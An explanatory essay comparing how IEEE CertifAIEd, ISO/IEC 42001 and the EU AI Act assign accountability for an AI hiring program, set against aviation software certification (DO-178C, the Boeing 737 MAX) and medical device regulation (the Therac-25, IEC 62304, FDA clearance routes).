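IEEE says its certification mark shows that a system conforms to ethical criteria, while IEEE's European site says the certification assesses "ethics governance" during design and implementation. The second description fits the evidence better. A certifier can confirm that the supplier measures its program's errors and has someone in charge of correcting them, but the mark sets no limit on how many errors the program makes.

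Buyers could also mistake the "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo for the certification mark. Since 2026, trained individuals have been able to pay $999 a year for a licence to put this logo on products. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification. The company pays $499 a year for each entry in the register of assessed products, and can upgrade to full certification for $2,999.

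IEEE keeps a registry of certified products but gives no total on its programme page. Known holders of its certification mark include the City of Vienna and the customs software company Digicust. IEEE announced Vienna's mark after a pilot project with the city's utility company, Wiener Stadtwerke. Digicust's certification process, run by the testing company TÜV SÜD, took about a year and ended in summer 2024, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*.

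### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. It applies ISO 9001's approach to AI, so its certificate covers the organisation within a stated scope.

To obtain a certificate, the hiring program's supplier would write an AI policy, allocate responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and assess their effects on people and society. It would then go through 38 controls, which cover matters such as the origin of data, event logs, a process for reporting concerns, and the division of responsibilities between the company, its suppliers and its customers. The supplier could leave out a control if it justified the omission in a statement of applicability. It would also have to audit itself, have its management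 review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

The certification body's auditors first check that the documents are in order, then visit the company to interview staff and sample records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies, which must use auditors who understand both AI and management systems and follow rules for calculating how long an audit should take. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide whether a certifier is competent, but unaccredited firms can still sell certificates.

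The company sets its own targets, so the certificate does not cover how any given model behaves. One supplier might release a hiring program only if men and women with similar records get similar rankings, while another might have no such rule and defend that choice in its risk assessment. Both could hold the certificate if they documented their decisions and followed their own procedures. The auditors do not test the program on sample applications, and the certificate remains valid when the supplier replaces the model. The general rules for certifiers of management systems forbid companies to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms.

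ISO/IEC 42001 can still improve accountability. If the supplier had properly applied the standard's control on responsibilities towards customers, it would have agreed with the supermarket, in a contract, which of them must deal with complaints about the penalty for career gaps. The certificate shows that the supplier has a process for making such decisions, and an employer choosing between suppliers might reasonably give it some weight.

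### Legal duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires accountability for systems it classes as high-risk and states who owes each duty. A provider develops a system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The supplier of the hiring program is therefore a provider, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act also covers a provider outside the EU if it places its system on the EU market.

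The Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the duties for programs that do this apply from December 2027, and a program already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.

**Technical documentation (Article 11).** Before selling the program, the supplier must document its purpose, design, data origins, tests and known limitations. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, and the supplier must keep the documentation for ten years. The 2026 amendments let smaller companies use a simplified form and extend this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

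The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications and monitor the system after its sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces this list, which contains no specific fields for a hiring program, so a hiring log does not have to show which recruiter accepted a ranking. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article does list minimum contents, including who verified each match.

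Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A woman who brings a discrimination claim after eight months might therefore find the program's full design file but no record of her own case.

Article 13 of the Act requires the supplier to give the supermarket, as deployer, instructions that state the program's purpose, its accuracy and how the supplier measured it, and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also show how well the program performs for particular groups of people. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a figure.

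**Human oversight (Article 14).** The supplier must design the program so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and ignore or overrule it, and so that it helps them stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). This duty is harder to meet in practice than on paper, because a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 applications will never overrule the program's treatment of number 340, even with full authority to do so.

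Under Article 17, on quality management, the provider must document how it controls design, testing, data, risks and incidents. The last of the 13 items the article lists is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The amended text makes the effort proportionate to the provider's size but maintains the required level of protection.

If the supermarket sold the program under its own brand or modified it substantially, it would take over responsibility as the provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must then give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose the program's known limitations and ways it can fail, and provide technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original supplier had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components must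 agree in writing what information and help they will give, with an exception for most free and open-source components. Breaking these rules can now lead to a fine. This is probably the Act's best answer to companies passing responsibility to one another, as happened to the woman, although it does more to settle who answers to regulators and business partners than who answers to her.

According to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, she can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. She can also obtain an explanation of an individual decision from her employer, who must cover the program's role and the main elements of the decision. Fines for breaking most of the Act's duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small mid-caps the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so the supplier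 in this example could be fined at most €1.8 million.

### Which systems a maker may assess itself

Nobody outside the provider has to check any of this before the hiring program goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for most of the listed high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit. Under the steps given in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the system meets the Act's requirements, and that its design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which must state the signatory's name and function, and adds the CE marking.

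Makers of biometric systems face a stricter rule. They may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, "common specifications" (technical requirements that the Commission adopts). Otherwise a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. No harmonised standard covers the technical requirements yet, so these makers would need a notified body.

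| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Programs for hiring, scoring exams or scoring credit | The maker |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Medical devices that need a notified body under medical law | A notified body, which also checks the AI Act's requirements |
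| Toys, lifts and similar products with AI safety components | The maker or a notified body, depending on the product's own law and the standards applied |
| Machinery | The maker or a notified body, under the Machinery Regulation |
| Aircraft | Aviation authorities, under aviation law |

Self-assessment suits hiring programs less well than many consumer goods. The Act does provide the penalties and powers of withdrawal that Carnahan and Phelps say can make a maker's declaration suitable. But missing out on a job because of a bad ranking is a serious harm, and rejected applicants seldom learn enough to report it, so the authorities may never hear of a faulty program. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

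A substantial modification requires a new assessment by the same route. But for systems that keep learning after their sale, changes from monthly retraining do not count as a substantial modification if the supplier described them in its original documentation. The supplier can thus certify a range of future behaviour, and the value of its declaration depends on how narrow that range is.

### Medical devices, machinery and aircraft

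AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if a notified body must assess the device, or the AI as a device in its own right, under medical device law. The program that looks for tumours on chest X-rays would normally fall into this class. Its maker follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, and the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. The European Union rewrote this provision in 2026 to say that the assessment also includes the quality management system under Article 17. The maker can add those requirements to the quality system it already runs under medical device law.

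Notified bodies for medical devices can assess compliance with the AI requirements if an earlier review has established their independence and competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some products, possibly including programs that sort emergency patients by urgency, are both medical devices and on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the amended text, these products follow the medical route, so being on the list does not entitle their makers to choose internal control. The Commission may also exempt products from particular AI Act duties where medical law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify the cases.

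The delivery robot counts as machinery, which the AI Act grouped with medical devices until July 2026. The amendments removed machinery from that group, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on documentation, logs, oversight and quality management. If the Commission meets that deadline, the robot's maker should end up with similar duties under the Regulation.

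The AI Act is tied less closely to aviation rules than to machinery rules. Only a few of its provisions apply to aircraft, mainly those on classification, testing in real conditions and amendments to other laws. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements "into account", a phrase that the 2026 amendments added to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law. The Commission may depart from those requirements after considering them, whereas the machinery rules must reflect them. A company that puts a learned model into a cockpit must therefore submit its evidence to the aviation authorities, and no notified body under the AI Act will examine it.

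### What the hiring program would leave on file

If the supplier went through all three procedures, the woman's lawyer could ask for quite different records from each:

| Record | IEEE CertifAIEd | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Organisation chart that includes the supply chain; a person in charge of ethics policy | Roles within the company; division of duties with suppliers and customers | Signed declaration by the provider; accountability framework; overseers assigned by the employer |
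| Design | Case for Ethics, design specifications, register of ethical issues | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability | Technical documentation, kept for ten years |
| Performance | Test records, accuracy figures, incidents and their remedies | Results against targets that the company set | Signed test reports; accuracy stated in the instructions |
| Individual rankings | Logs of inputs, outcomes and who did what | Event logs, as far as the company decided to keep them | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
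| Outside review | Certifier's assessment report | Certification body's audit reports | None required before sale |

Her lawyer would probably learn most about who handled her application from the CertifAIEd file, because it is the only one whose criteria expressly include logs that link actions to people. But the programme is voluntary and gives her no right to see the file. Under the AI Act she has a right to an explanation and an authority to complain to, though the log behind the explanation may not include the recruiter's name. The ISO/IEC 42001 file would help her least with her own ranking, but it might help her show that the supplier had considered the effect on carers and accepted it, or had never considered it.

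None of these files alone would show whether the program routinely marks carers down. Somebody would have to compare the rankings of many applicants, and the logs might not record who was a carer. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Since July 2026 it has also allowed deployers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health for the same purpose. The supermarket may now use such data to compare applicants' rankings, but the new provision does not require it to.

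## How aviation certifies software by the severity of its failures

The supplier of the hiring program could meet all three sets of requirements without anybody setting a limit on how many applicants it may wrongly reject. Aviation regulators start with such limits. The maker of a large aircraft lists what its systems do, works out the worst that could happen if each function failed, and must show that failures with worse effects will be rarer. The severity of the failure also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software.

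A thrust reverser redirects part of a jet engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Suppose a new airliner has a computer, the controller, that determines when the reversers may open. If one opened during the climb, the aircraft might break up, as happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, killing all 223 people on board.

Four documents govern most of the work on such a controller. Section 25.1309 of the US regulations for large aircraft is the only one with the force of law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching rule. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE, covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, including the choice of development assurance levels. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds non-binding advice on applying it. ARP4761A, also from SAE, sets out methods for assessing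 safety. DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, lists what developers of airborne software have to achieve. A company may propose another way to satisfy the regulators. But a company that takes the DO-178C route must follow it in all applicable respects, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

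### From a function to a permitted probability

The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, and ask what would happen if each one stopped working, worked incorrectly or operated when it shouldn't. The computer scientist John Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that loss of function is often the least serious failure. Pilots still have wheel brakes if a thrust reverser fails to open after landing, but they may be unable to recover if one opens in flight. Engineers also have to consider combinations of failures, because two that are minor separately can be hazardous together.

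They then put each failure into one of five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on section 25.1309, lists the classes and the probability allowed for each. The last column shows the development assurance level that normally corresponds to each class.

| Class | Worst effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
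| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

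The figure of one in a billion goes back to work on Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one accident in ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

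Rushby gives another derivation, which assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that fly about ten million hours in total. Fleets have since become much larger. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would accumulate 450 million hours. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would then have about a 36 per cent chance of happening at least once. That is hard to reconcile with the regulation's term for such failures, "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects one in the life of the fleet. The FAA treats the number only as an aid to judgement, and meeting it is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the old values because aircraft designed to them and to its other guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

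### Adding up the failures of physical parts

Engineers can calculate the probability that a sensor or a lock will fail, because they know from experience how often such parts fail. They use a fault tree, which starts with a catastrophe and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose an electrical fault makes the reverser controller send a false signal to open once in 100,000 flight hours. That is 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Section 25.1309 would rule out the design anyway, because it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The maker therefore adds a lock on a separate circuit. A reverser can then open in flight only if the lock is already broken when the false signal arrives. If the lock is broken for no more than one ten-thousandth of the time, the probability falls to at most one in a billion per flight hour. Multiplying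 the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the controller and the lock share a power supply, one electrical fault might defeat both.

A broken lock is also easy to miss, because the reverser works normally without it. Engineers call this a latent failure. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the earlier US regulations did not stop the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and another failure could together cause a disaster. Since September 2024, makers have had to eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical and limit how likely the rest are to be present. They must also list the necessary inspections among the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks.

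The assessment also covers pilots, but it assigns no probability to crew error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one. If specialists judge that the crew would recognise a failure and could deal with it without excessive work, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will do so.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistakes, so a second computer running the same program may fail at the same moment as the first and gives little protection.

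Nobody measures a failure rate for this software. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that there is no agreed way to calculate one for design errors. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by engineers from NASA, the FAA and industry, says that statistical quality control works well for physical devices but not for software. Testing could not confirm the target failure rate either, because one controller would need more than 100,000 years to run for a billion hours.

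Regulators instead ask for development assurance, planned work to find and correct mistakes at every stage. The rigour required depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Because an unwanted opening in flight is catastrophic, the controller's software starts at level A. ARP4754B allows some reduction where two independent parts would both have to fail, so the maker might be able to develop the controller and the lock's electronics to level B. This example assumes the maker keeps the controller at level A.

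DO-178C then sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry. Each objective specifies a result, such as software requirements that comply with those of the wider system, and the developer chooses how to achieve it. Other objectives cover plans, design, code, testing and control over changes.

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, although the permitted probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred. They differ more in how much independent checking they require. Somebody other than the developer must confirm 33 of the objectives at level A, compared with 21 at level B, 8 at C and 5 at D. An engineer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the code, so a second reader matters more than the count of objectives suggests.

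### Tracing a requirement to its code and tests

The airliner's designers might require the reversers to open only on the ground, and only when a pilot asks. Software engineers make this more exact by requiring the controller to open the reversers if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight or the wheels are spinning. They break this down into low-level requirements that name specific signals and timings, and a programmer writes the code from those.

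Testers write their tests from the requirements, because a test based on the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had written, right or wrong. The developer also records links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can start from a requirement and find the matching code and test results, or start from a line of code and find out why it is there. The reviewer can also spot requirements that have no test, and code that has no requirement and so might do something nobody intended.

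DO-178C calls a software requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level requirement a derived requirement. For example, a software engineer may decide that the wheels must spin for half a second before the controller accepts the signal, because the sensor sometimes gives false readings. This precaution is sensible, but it also delays the thrust reversers on a short, wet runway. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the developer has to explain each derived requirement and pass it back to the people assessing the safety of the whole system. They may know about the short runway even if the software engineer doesn't.

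### Four tests instead of eight

Tests can miss faults in code they never run, so DO-178C requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests cover. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

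The reverser decision has the form "A and (B or C)". A means that the pilot has pulled the lever, B that the landing gear is carrying weight, and C that the wheels are spinning. Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations. Four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Open the reversers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
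| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. In general, the tool maker LDRA notes, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2 to the power *n*. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

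Running only four tests can miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets and writes "A and B or C", which many programming languages read as "(A and B) or C". The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Yet the program would open the reversers whenever the wheels were spinning, even just after take-off with the lever untouched. A different set of four tests would catch the mistake. If test 2 had the wheels spinning, no weight on the gear and the lever not pulled, comparing it with test 4 would still show the effect of A, and the faulty program would fail test 2. This error would also show up the first time the aircraft taxied, but a subtler one might not.

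MC/DC thus checks how thoroughly a program has been tested and does not prove that the program is correct. Rushby sees two further benefits. It pushes developers to write very detailed requirements, since tests based on the requirements could not otherwise cover every branch of the code, and it exposes code that no such test can reach. None of this transfers easily to a neural network, and EASA will not at first accept machine learning in items at level A or B, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

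### Does the rigour work?

Regulators set safety targets as failure rates, but DO-178C's objectives concern correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures a hundred times rarer.

His answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is to ask how likely it is that a program has no dangerous flaws at all. A perfect program never causes a safety failure, so

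P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect and require extensive testing to show that it is still unlikely to fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, so their approach depends entirely on making imperfection unlikely. More objectives and more independent checks can plausibly reduce the probability of imperfection, although nobody can say by how much.

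Rushby estimated from known incidents that recent aircraft software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often, which is at least a hundred times the rate permitted for catastrophic failures. He suggested that the development process might leave about one chance in 10,000 of a dangerous flaw, and that heavy testing of complete aircraft supplied the rest of the protection. His figures are rough and apply to DO-178B, the previous edition, but judging from them, level A software does not seem to achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours through its development process alone.

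Aviation software nevertheless had a very good safety record when Rushby wrote, and nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He gave part of the credit to experienced companies, slow change in aircraft design and careful investigation of accidents, none of which a software standard can supply. NASA's Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, also accept that aviation software has a good record, but find that little is known about whether such standards work.

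Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument that DO-178C leaves unstated in *Explicate ’78*, a later study for the FAA. They observed that this argument relies on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the wider system. If those are wrong, a developer can meet all 71 objectives and still produce a dangerous program. Rushby had already written that essentially all the known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

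### Who sees the evidence

On IEEE 7001's scale, this system would score well for certifiers and accident investigators and poorly for the public. Certifiers can examine the plans, requirements, code and test results, and they review the work at several stages. In the United States, company employees approved by the FAA do much of this oversight. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for this arrangement is that company engineers know the system better than outsiders do and that the FAA could not supply enough staff of its own.

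Pilots need much less information, but they need it quickly. Section 25.1309 requires systems to alert them to unsafe conditions in time to act, and the FAA wants these alerts to be "timely, obvious, clear, and unambiguous". The approved flight manual must describe what the crew should do after a failure. This transparency is part of the safety case, because a maker may classify a failure as less severe if the crew can recognise it and respond.

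Investigators use flight recorders after an accident. One stores readings from the aircraft's instruments and controls, another the sounds in the cockpit, and both have armoured memories that can survive a crash and a fire. Under international rules, the investigators must be independent and aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. In the United States they work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA and can criticise it.

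The public can read the final accident report, but companies do not publish their hazard assessments or test results. Even researchers who study certification therefore learn about a flaw mainly after it has caused an incident. Passengers have to trust the regulator, and whether that trust is justified depends on how closely the regulator has examined the unpublished data.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

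On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor activated a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

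The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal tail. The first version, for high speeds, needed two kinds of signal to activate and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time based on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

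Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail as a familiar kind of fault and correct it within seconds. In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure, so its test pilots did not face the several alarms that went off at once on the accident flights. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

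This classification weakened all the later steps. Section 25.1309 does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor, which a "major" rating allowed. Investigators found that the software had worked as Boeing specified. The error lay in the specification and in what Boeing expected of pilots, so better tracing or more coverage tests would not have helped.

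The pilots could not have looked up MCAS in their manual. In 2016, Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the manual and pilot training, and the FAA officials responsible agreed without knowing about the more powerful version. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing had also known since 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

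The FAA also provided little independent check. It had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The argument for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the system closely, but their knowledge is of limited use if it does not reach the regulator.

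Within weeks of the first crash, investigators could see from the flight recorders that a sensor had given false readings and that the pilots had repeatedly countered unwanted movements of the tail. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping these movements and let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was still working on new software when the second aircraft crashed.

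Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counteract. The manuals describe it, and pilots must train in a simulator.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires aircraft makers to tell the FAA about systems that can change the aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and companies may not put undue pressure on them. The Act also called for aircraft makers to run safety management systems, formal processes for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) put this requirement into the regulations. Like management-system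 certificates under ISO standards, this requirement applies to the company rather than to any one aircraft.

The stricter rule on latent failures, also from 2024, came from working groups that began in the 1990s and finished in 2010, so it is not really a response to the MAX. The false sensor reading was also not the kind of hidden second fault that the rule covers. The FAA's new guidance on section 25.1309 addresses the problem more directly, because it carries out an instruction in the 2020 Act to have makers clearly document failures and the time pilots need to respond. Makers may still assume that a crew will handle a failure correctly, but the FAA now expects them to consider what would happen if the crew reacted late or not at all.

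## How medicine approves devices by intended use and clinical evidence

Medical regulators, like aviation authorities, grade products by the harm they could do, but they do not set a permitted failure rate for each grade. They ask whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the maker sells it. A test that misses one patient in ten may be approved if patients would otherwise go untested. Makers can measure an error rate this high directly by trying the test on several hundred people and counting the errors, which nobody can do for a failure that should happen once in a billion hours.

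Intended use also determines whether a regulator oversees a program at all. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the software that the law exempts. The list includes programs for hospital administration, healthy living and patient records. It also includes some programs that advise health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the advice, so transparency can exempt a product from regulation. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the program that looks for tumours on chest X-rays is a device regardless of how transparent it is.

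### The Therac-25

In the early 1980s, regulators paid little attention to the software inside medical machines. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

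The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the target and other equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could reach the patient directly. Earlier models had independent hardware that blocked the beam in that case. AECL left most of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

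In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program missed part of the change, so the machine fired the wrong beam. It displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator was used to frequent harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose.

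A different flaw caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, the following January. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. It added one to this one-byte variable on every pass, so the variable returned to zero on every 256th. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the variable was zero, so the program skipped the check.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, but put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without any apparent justification. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They blamed a small switch, changed it, and announced that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer, but the overdoses in Texas and Washington happened after this change.

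The older Therac-20 had the Tyler flaw too, but its separate hardware blew a fuse instead of letting the beam through. As a result, few people had noticed the flaw, and AECL had taken the older machines' record as evidence that the software was sound. The FDA had reasoned similarly when it let the Therac-25 onto the US market as equivalent to earlier machines. After the accidents, the agency began asking manufacturers for much more software documentation, and in 1991 it issued guidance on reviewing device software.

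### ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

Two international standards now cover the work that AECL left out. ISO 14971, first published in 2000 and last revised in 2019, sets out how a manufacturer manages risk. The manufacturer of the chest X-ray program would start with the program's intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital running it on children when its developers had trained it only on adults. It would then list the hazards, such as a missed tumour that might delay treatment by months, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each.

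When a risk is too high, ISO 14971 requires the maker to reduce it, first through safer design, then through protective measures such as an alarm or an interlock, and last through warnings in the manual. If the maker still judges the remaining risk too high, it must weigh that risk against the medical benefit. It must also revise the whole analysis as reports arrive from hospitals. The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the maker writes its own criteria, which a regulator or notified body can challenge. This gives the reviewer more to argue about than aviation's table of probabilities does.

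IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, deals with how companies develop and maintain device software. It has three classes:

| Class | Worst harm to which a software failure could contribute | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or only a risk that the maker can accept | Planning, requirements, system tests, control of changes and faults |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Design of the software's architecture, checks on individual units, integration tests |
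| C | Death or serious injury | Detailed design of each unit and stricter criteria for accepting it |

When a maker assigns the class, it must assume that the software will fail, so an estimate like AECL's four in a billion would have no place in the analysis. The maker may, however, take into account protection outside the software, so an independent interlock on a radiotherapy machine might justify a lower class for its control program. The logic resembles aviation's development assurance levels, but IEC 62304 is much less demanding than DO-178C. It does not specify a measure of test coverage like MC/DC or how many checks someone other than the developer must carry out.

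Neither standard is compulsory in itself, but makers cite them because regulators accept them as evidence. AEYE Health cited them for a retinal screening program that the FDA cleared in 2022, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA documents.

### Three routes to the American market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I is for low risk and includes eye charts, which makers can sell without prior FDA review. Class II is for moderate risk and includes most AI-enabled devices. Class III is for high risk and includes implanted defibrillators.

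| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A comparable device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind and of low or moderate risk | General rules and a set of special ones are enough to control its risks |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Its own evidence, normally clinical, of safety and effectiveness |

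The first route, 510(k), is named after a section of the law, and the older device is called the predicate. To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker has data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data need not come from a trial on patients. By July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, or 96 per cent, had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

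A company can change a device's regulatory route by changing the intended use it claims. Suppose it sells a program to measure lung nodules that a radiologist has already marked. It can probably find a predicate and test the program by comparing its measurements with those of experts. If it sells much the same program to clear healthy patients without a radiologist looking at the scan, the intended use is new. An error that the radiologist would have caught now reaches the patient, so the FDA is likely to want clinical evidence.

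### Notified bodies in Europe

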